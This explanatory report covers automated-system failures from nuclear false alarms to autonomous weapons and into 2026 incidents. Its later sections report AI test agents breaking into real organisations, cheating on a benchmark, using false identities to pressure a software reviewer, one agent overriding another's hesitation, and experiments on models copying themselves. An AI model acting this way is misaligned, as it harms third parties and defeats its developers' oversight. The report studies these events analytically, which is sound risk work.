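On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Relations were already very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new satellites and expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar, which would have picked up incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov reported the alert as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off cloud tops, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

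The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said in an NPR interview, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), that Petrov should have passed the warning to his superiors under the rules he had learned. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But they would have had less time to decide, and no radar evidence for several minutes.

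In all three years, people rejected the alarm partly because a separate source contradicted it. American designers had built the warning system to use both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which detect the missile itself. Backups give this protection when they don't share a weakness. Officers would lose it if software combined all the sensor data into one assessment and showed them nothing else. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* raises a similar worry about AI, that a call to NORAD might settle nothing if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

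The timing of the American alarms also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that they would have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. They could have coincided with a test. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise. One appeared to follow a path unusual enough for NORAD to call a threat conference.

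### From false alarms to a yearly probability

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to calculate how often such an alarm would end in war. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to show which combinations of events lead to an accident. For an inadvertent war, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to treat it as serious enough to wake the president, and the president has to order a launch. The same applies on the Russian side. In simplified form:

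rate of war = sum over each kind of alarm (alarms per year × chance that it reaches a leader × chance that the leader launches)

chance of at least one war in a year = 1 − e^(−rate)

The researchers took alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian rates were similar. Each year, NORAD held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences on possible threats, and either none or two at the next level. The researchers also assumed that a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962 would most likely happen about once in 50 years and last 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, even a first-level alarm could reach a leader if officers failed to explain it in time.

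The chance of that failure depends heavily on how much time officers have. In the model, if explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and w minutes are available, the chance of running out of time is e^(−w/y). If an explanation takes two minutes on average, officers would fail about 0.7 percent of the time with ten minutes available and about 8 percent of the time with five. The researchers therefore recommended moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast to give its leaders longer to decide. In the model, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent when both countries did this.

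The results differ according to whether a leader might believe an alarm in calm times:

| Assumption | Median yearly chance of war | Mean | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch at any time | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 0.02 to 7 percent |
| A leader would launch only in a crisis | 0.3 percent | 1 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of war within 50 years would be about 1 percent at the bottom of the range and about 97 percent at the top.

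The range is so wide mainly because most of the steps between an alarm and a war have never happened. The researchers knew of only one false alarm that led a president to consider firing. In 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled an American submarine missile, and Boris Yeltsin did not launch. The model starts by treating every probability as equally likely. If something has not happened in n opportunities, its probability p then has the distribution (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which has an average of 1/(n + 2). After one alarm and no launch, the average probability of a launch is one in three, and the 90 percent range runs from about 3 to 78 percent. If presidents are much more cautious than that, the low end of the final estimate is more plausible.

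The long peace since 1945 does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only yearly chances above about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Their alarm records are old, because NORAD stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s. The model also treats alarms as random events unrelated to politics, although a crisis brings more exercises and missile movements that sensors can misread. The estimate supports the view that the risk is not negligible and helps compare safety measures, but it can't show whether the yearly chance is nearer one in 50 or one in 5,000.

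### One error in a whole fleet of weapons

A faulty warning system can cause mass death only if a leader acts on its warning, but an autonomous weapon, which finds and attacks targets without a person approving each one, could kill people directly. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, proposed judging such weapons by their "damage potential", the harm one could do before a person could correct it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's explosive power, how much ammunition it carries, how far and fast it operates, and how long the correction takes.

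Scharre compared weapons that home in on enemy radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive into any enemy radar it finds. If both mistook an airport's radar for a military one, the Harpy would have far more time and a much larger area in which to come across an airport, but it could still destroy only one. A reusable drone with several missiles, which he treated as hypothetical, could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all.

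Identical drones would also share the same flaw. If 500 of them each fired four missiles at the wrong targets and each missile killed two people, 4,000 people would die. Scharre argued that human soldiers are safer in this respect because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

That holds only where people are free to use their judgement. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's instructions told the duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so the same false signal led to the same response twice in four days. Soldiers who follow the same rules and rely on the same faulty screen can also make the same mistake. But they have more chances than a drone to notice that something is wrong, and an order to stop can reach them even when a drone's radio link has failed.

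### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known real case involves the American Patriot air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, the signal meant to identify it as friendly had failed, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

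On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending to wait before firing, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

In a review of Patriot's performance published in 2005, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised a largely automatic way of operating and training that taught crews to trust the software. The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. A fast-moving object was therefore far more likely to be an allied aircraft than a missile.

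These shootings are good evidence that people under time pressure may approve a machine's mistake, and that a crew may misunderstand what its machine is about to do. They are weaker evidence that a whole fleet could fail, because dozens of Patriot units were in the region, but the two fatal errors happened ten days apart and had different immediate causes.

| Failure | What the machine reported | Deaths | Cost | Degree of autonomy |
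|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | a massive Soviet strike | 0 | part of the $16 million repair | automated system; people decided |
| NORAD, 1980 | 2 to 2,020 missiles | 0 | part of the $16 million repair | automated system; people decided |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | five missiles | 0 | – | automated system; people decided |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | an anti-radar missile | 2 | one aircraft | automated classification; crew approved |
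| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | a ballistic missile | 1 | one aircraft | automated system in automatic firing mode |

### Flash war

Some writers fear that two countries' autonomous weapons could start a conflict before either government understood what was happening. They call this a "flash war", after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Suppose both countries send armed drones to patrol a disputed sea. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires, drones on the other side return fire, and each exchange triggers a wider automatic response. Scharre thought countries might well send autonomous drones on such patrols in a crisis, because no pilot would be at risk and the drones could defend themselves if an enemy jammed their radio links.

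The only evidence so far comes from exercises. In a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran at the RAND Corporation and described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. One game with imaginary forces can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

The comparison with share trading also overstates the risk in some ways. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but a ship needs hours to come within range, and a drone soon needs more fuel and ammunition, which people supply. For fighting to escalate in this way, each government would also have to let its machines retaliate well beyond self-defence, and the danger of losing control is a strong reason not to. But the comparison understates the risk in another way, because no authority can pause a battle between two enemies or reverse the deaths, whereas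 an exchange can pause trading for everyone and cancel the worst trades afterwards.

A flash war is therefore more plausible as the start of a crisis than as a direct cause of mass death. Machines could sink several ships within minutes, but killing millions of people would almost certainly take further decisions by leaders, who would be angry, short of time and unsure who had fired first.

### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

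A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate with one another. The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could do harm on that scale and could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. Because a swarm does not need a pilot for each drone, an attacker could enlarge it just by buying more drones.

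In a 2018 paper classifying possible AI catastrophes, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued that drones could cause a global catastrophe only if they were produced in enormous numbers. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, thought drone swarms were unlikely to reach that scale soon. They argued that production limits and high costs kept swarms from competing with existing weapons of mass destruction.

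Drone production has grown very quickly since then, and a rough calculation shows which part of their argument still holds. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30 percent succeed and each kills one person:

| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost at $500 each |
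|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (major disaster) | about 3,300 | $1.7 million |
| 1 million (threshold used by Maas and colleagues) | 3.3 million | $1.7 billion |
| 10 million (global catastrophe) | 33 million | $17 billion |

Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million such drones in 2025, so a large state could now afford and manufacture enough for the second row. Logistics remain a serious obstacle because most of these drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres. An attacker would have to carry millions of them, with explosives and charged batteries, close to the victims and launch them before anyone intervened. Nearly all of today's drones also have human pilots, and software that could find people without help would add to the price. A state that wanted to kill millions could do it much more easily with nuclear warheads, which several countries already have.

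The table also describes misuse, in the form of a deliberate attack. A swarm could kill 1,000 people by mistake only if its owner launched thousands of armed drones near civilians and most of the drones misidentified targets in the same way. This could happen in a war fought in cities. An accident on the scale of the third row is very hard to imagine, because nobody would fly 33 million armed drones near crowds of civilians without intending a massacre.

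Maas and colleagues considered AI in or around nuclear command systems much more dangerous than swarms. Nuclear weapons already exist, so a failure would only have to affect the decision to use them.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would act or advise in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

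Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

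An earlier test suggests that such behaviour varies between models. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, published a set of 400 foreign-policy scenarios in 2025 and tested seven models on them. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models may give different advice about the same crisis.

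The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Twenty-one games are a small sample, and all of them used one designer's rules, which listed nuclear strikes among the ordinary options. The models faced no public, no allies and no generals who might refuse an order. They may also have recognised the exercise as a game and played to win. Payne did not run the same games with human players, so his results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on some individual actions and changed with the instructions the models received.

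Payne's games are more useful as a warning about the advice language models might give. No government has announced a plan to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but an officer might ask one to summarise intelligence or compare possible responses. A model that seldom suggests backing down could narrow the choices a leader sees.

### Promises to keep people in control

The United States made the most detailed promise in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, which commits it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. In its defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a nuclear order.

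In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such commitment with the United States, but it is narrower than the United States' own commitment because it does not mention the information a leader uses to decide. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all came from errors in that kind of information, while people had complete control of the weapons.

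Russia has made no comparable public pledge. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act. Little is known publicly about how the system has changed since.

None of these promises is a treaty, and none provides for inspections. Inspectors can count missiles and submarines, but to check that a rival's command software leaves a decision to a person, they would have to examine some of the most secret programs any state owns.

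## Do AI agents make larger failures possible?

Unlike the machines described so far, an AI agent can search for systems that nobody put under its control. During security tests in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents found and broke into the systems of real organisations.

### What an agent does when it gets stuck

An ordinary program that cannot finish its task stops or repeats the same error, as the alarm software did before the 2003 blackout. An AI agent can keep trying other ways until it succeeds or runs out of time. This persistence is much of what makes agents useful. It also makes them harder to predict, because more freedom to choose tools and actions creates more possible paths between the goal people set and the result they get, as Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University argue in Down To Earth.

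Large numbers of agents also behave differently from large numbers of ordinary programs. A thousand copies of a faulty program fail in the same way, but a thousand agents can make a thousand different attempts. If each agent has a chance p of finding a way into a system, and the attempts are independent, then for n agents:

chance that at least one gets in = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will succeed. If the agents can exchange messages, the successful one can then share its method with the others. This estimate is too high for copies of one model, because they tend to try similar things.

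### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products. About 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Down To Earth.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have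 raised their scores.

Working together made the agents more capable, but they did not reliably restrain one another. They divided the work and shared their findings, although they sometimes interfered with each other. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company's investigators traced the break-in to its agents the next day. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI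 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI (2026) later found that its agents had used four accounts on four other online services. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

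Nobody was hurt, and neither company has published a cost. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million in 2025, so it would take more than 200 average breaches to reach the $1 billion threshold for a severe incident. OpenAI may have borne the largest expense itself, because it delayed training runs for new models while it improved its security.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earlier warning signs and the last six days before detection fall outside that period. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", and OpenAI also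 used the term "warning shot".

### Breaches at Anthropic and a British institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

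In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another case, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems before an automatic security check removed it about an hour later. Anthropic reported no injuries and gave no figure for the cost. The earliest break-in happened in April, three months before the search, and the two organisations that Anthropic contacted first had not noticed anything. Victims may therefore have missed other incidents.

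The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, while Mythos 5 returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. That explanation favours the company's product, but the false instructions support it. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

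The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused.

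AISI ended the tests within an hour of its first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no real-world harm from the behaviour, so this incident was even less severe than the break-in at Hugging Face. But it warned that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people paying attention.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21 percent, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted failed attempts too, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Neither figure shows how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use, where safeguards are normally on.

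Other cases are less certain. Investigators have linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, but RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to ifeng's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

### Two programs that spread by themselves

Worms, which are much simpler programs than AI agents, have spread across the internet for decades by copying themselves from machine to machine. None of the 2026 agents spread this way.

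Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first famous worm on 2 November 1988. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Morris worried that administrators would defeat it by faking that check, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same computers until the machines slowed to a halt. A rough guess at the time was that the worm affected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

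Morris released the worm deliberately and without permission, but he apparently did not mean to disable computers, so the overload was a failure. Within about a day, programmers at several universities had worked out how to stop the worm. But many institutions had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which delayed the emails telling them how to remove it.

NotPetya was an attack, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. The program began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through an update to a widely used Ukrainian accounting package. It spread through company networks in many countries and made the data on infected computers unusable. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, which is ten times the threshold for a severe incident and a tenth of the threshold for a major disaster.

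The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. It had lost every copy but one of the records that control access to its network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected the computer that held it.

| Event | Scale | Deaths | Measured harm or cost | Degree of autonomy |
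|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | perhaps 6,000 computers | none known | $100,000 to $10 million | automated program |
| NotPetya, 2017 (attack) | companies in many countries | no toll established | over $10 billion | automated program |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | about 700 agents in the attack | 0 | some private data and credentials; no cost published | autonomous agents |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | 6 of 141,006 runs | none reported | several hundred database rows; software run on 15 systems | autonomous agents |
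| AISI's tests, 2026 | 10 of 122 runs | 0 | no real-world harm found | autonomous agents |

NotPetya followed fixed instructions and was by far the most destructive of the five. It did so much damage because it was built to destroy data and because many companies had connected their computers in ways that let it spread.

### Amodei's botnet warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a future group of agents could do far more damage than NotPetya. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the July agents did little economic harm, but that a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely), and that this might cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

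He was writing in September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027. He warned about what agents could do by then but gave no probability that they would do it. At $200 billion, the damage would be 20 times NotPetya's and would easily count as a major disaster. For that to happen as a failure, agents would have to be capable enough, pursue a goal that led them to build a botnet, spread very widely, keep running, survive attempts to remove them and cause extremely expensive damage.

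The strongest evidence is for capability. In July, OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws in the systems of two companies, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach a similar level soon. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts. However, people ran the Calif project, and Sabin notes that OpenAI's agents had their safety filters switched off. The July attack is therefore weaker evidence about products on public sale, but developers themselves run models without those filters.

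There is only partial evidence that agents would form a goal that involves hijacking millions of devices and keeping control of them. The July attack shows that an agent can carry out an attack without intending harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But breaking into one company for test answers is a much smaller project than hijacking millions of devices. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Anthropic saw no sign in its three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself to other computers. A criminal could give agents such a goal, but that would be misuse rather than a failure of the agents.

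### How far and how long a botnet could spread

Ordinary botnets can hijack devices very quickly. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak that November, according to ifeng. If it began with one device, the number infected doubled about 16 times that first day, or about once every 90 minutes. At that rate, it would have reached all of the roughly 20 billion devices now online in a little over two days.

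Mirai stopped far short of that because it could infect only devices with particular weaknesses. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, made a similar point about Amodei's warning. She told Sabin that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, and she considers taking over all of it nearly impossible and very expensive. An agent might get further than Mirai by finding a different weakness in each kind of device. A single repair, like the one programmers used against the Morris worm, would then be less likely to stop it.

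Agents also need far more computing power than a worm does. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can cut off a swarm that uses its model, and someone has to pay for the computers that run a freely available model. OpenAI's account of the July attack fits Lee's argument, since it does not describe any model copying itself to outside computers.

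In October, Anthropic published experiments on how agents might escape this limit. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) could already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The models spread across a simplified test network but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested they could get enough computing power by combining many cheap hijacked devices. It said small models could copy themselves without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

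This is difficult because the models are large. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes. That is several times the memory of a typical smart television, whereas Mirai needed well under a megabyte. A model divided among many televisions would also run slowly, because the parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections. Agents could avoid both problems by hijacking powerful computers in data centres, but the owners of those computers monitor them more closely than most people monitor their televisions.

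Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed by Anthropic's experiments. He told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make" and that he saw some "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because there might be no single place to shut down a worm that could improvise and did not rely on a central service.

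Ordinary botnets already last a long time, partly because owners rarely notice that their devices have been hijacked. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. That is only about one in 7,000 of the devices online. Human operators ran the botnets and sold access to other criminals.

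The evidence on cleanup is mostly encouraging. Maersk recovered from NotPetya in ten days, Hugging Face removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines within days, and AISI shut down its tests in an hour. But Anthropic suggests that a future program could change its methods to avoid removal, and none of these defenders faced one that did.

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to use a freely available model on its own computers instead.

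### What would cost hundreds of billions

Amodei does not explain how he arrived at "hundreds of billions of dollars". Dhamani asked what it would mean to "take over" the internet, and the cost depends largely on the answer. If a botnet did nothing except survive, the main cost would be what owners spent removing it. At $200 a device, cleaning or replacing 3 million devices would cost $600 million, less than the cost of a severe incident. At the same rate, the cost would reach $200 billion if a billion devices were infected.

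Shutting down the internet would be much more expensive. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion a day. If losing the internet stopped a fifth of that, the cost would pass $200 billion in about three days, not subtracting any work that people made up later. But agents that needed the internet to communicate would have a reason to keep it running, so a shutdown would more likely come from an accident like Morris's or from defenders disconnecting their networks.

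Agents may be able to cause great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, technology chief of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could do "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The figure is his opinion, and his company sells protection against attacks. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each spread from one supplier's update and cost billions. To repeat this by accident, agents would have to break into such a supplier while pursuing another goal and then disrupt its customers' computers.

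Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people who predict one do not show how they get from concept to reality. His criticism applies better to the total cost and the claim about the entire internet than to the break-ins, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all published detailed accounts of what their agents did. Anthropic's October experiments also supplied some of the missing steps, although only under controlled conditions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Global News that nobody yet knows how likely AI models are to spread by themselves. She said the likelihood is "not zero", but that such spread is not guaranteed either.

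### Losing control for days or for good

OpenAI lacked full control of its agents for much of July but later regained it. Researchers usually reserve the term "loss of control" for something more lasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, none of the 2026 incidents was a loss of control, but a botnet that nobody could remove would be. Some researchers also fear losses of control that end in human extinction, which would require much more than a botnet.

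According to the assessment, humans could lose control of AI systems only if the systems had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. The experts found early signs of the necessary abilities in existing systems, but not at the level that loss of control would require. They described the possible harm as extreme and the likelihood as uncertain, and noted that expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly.

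The *International AI Safety Report* was published in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described the evidence of such abilities as growing but judged the abilities insufficient. It cited the earlier report for that judgement, so the two documents should not count as separate assessments.

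The July attack provided new evidence on all three conditions. The agents were more able to get around controls than OpenAI had expected, and they did so without instructions. They had the opportunity because OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards on computers that it had not isolated well enough. Opportunity is the easiest of the three for developers to change. OpenAI has since restricted internet access in its tests and begun isolating its test machines more strictly, and AISI now lets an agent under test use the internet only if there is a specific reason.

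## How is catastrophic AI failure argued for and against?

No AI failure has yet come near the size of a major disaster, although AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026 without being told to. People who expect a catastrophe therefore have no past example to reason from. Some draw on the study of industrial accidents. Others estimate how likely each step is between a misbehaving AI system and a catastrophe, or describe how small harms could add up to a large one.

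### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents like this one in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He sorted technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling leaves people little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A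 nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system will sometimes fail badly however carefully people run it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow argued that managers of complex, tightly coupled systems have to meet two conflicting needs. The people nearest to a problem need the freedom to investigate and improvise, because complex systems can behave strangely, but everyone also has to follow a drilled procedure, because tight coupling leaves no time for improvising. He thought no organisation could do both. Adding safety devices would not solve the problem, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could live with chemical plants and airliners if their owners made them safer.

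Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen, but not how often or how large they will be. The accident at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion to clean up and caused no known deaths. Perrow also offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, so a supporter can decide that a system was too complex after it has had an accident.

### Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear weapons

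Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems but had very few disasters. In the 1980s they studied American air traffic controllers, the staff of a nuclear plant and the crews of two Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, sailors mostly about 20 years old launch and land aircraft in quick succession on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons.

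The carrier crews had avoided Perrow's dilemma. In quiet periods they followed rank and procedure. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever was closest to the problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. The crews also trained constantly and rewarded people who reported their own mistakes. One sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne planes to land bases until the tool was found, and commended the sailor the next day.

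Aircraft carrier crews land planes every day and learn from frequent small errors. Operators of many other dangerous systems lack this advantage. Those who handle nuclear weapons, for example, can't practise a real nuclear war.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found many close calls, even though this should have been a favorable case for the high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a base fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the order to take off to sound instead, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

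In another case, the danger came from a bomber that served as a backup for communications with the American radar station at Thule, Greenland. Its crew's job was to circle the station and confirm that it still existed if communications failed. In January 1968, the bomber crashed near the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

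Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. But no accident caused a nuclear explosion or a war, as the high-reliability researchers would have expected. The close calls show that individual safeguards failed repeatedly, though never all at once. A few decades are too short to tell how much of that was due to skill and how much to luck.

### Accident theory applied to AI

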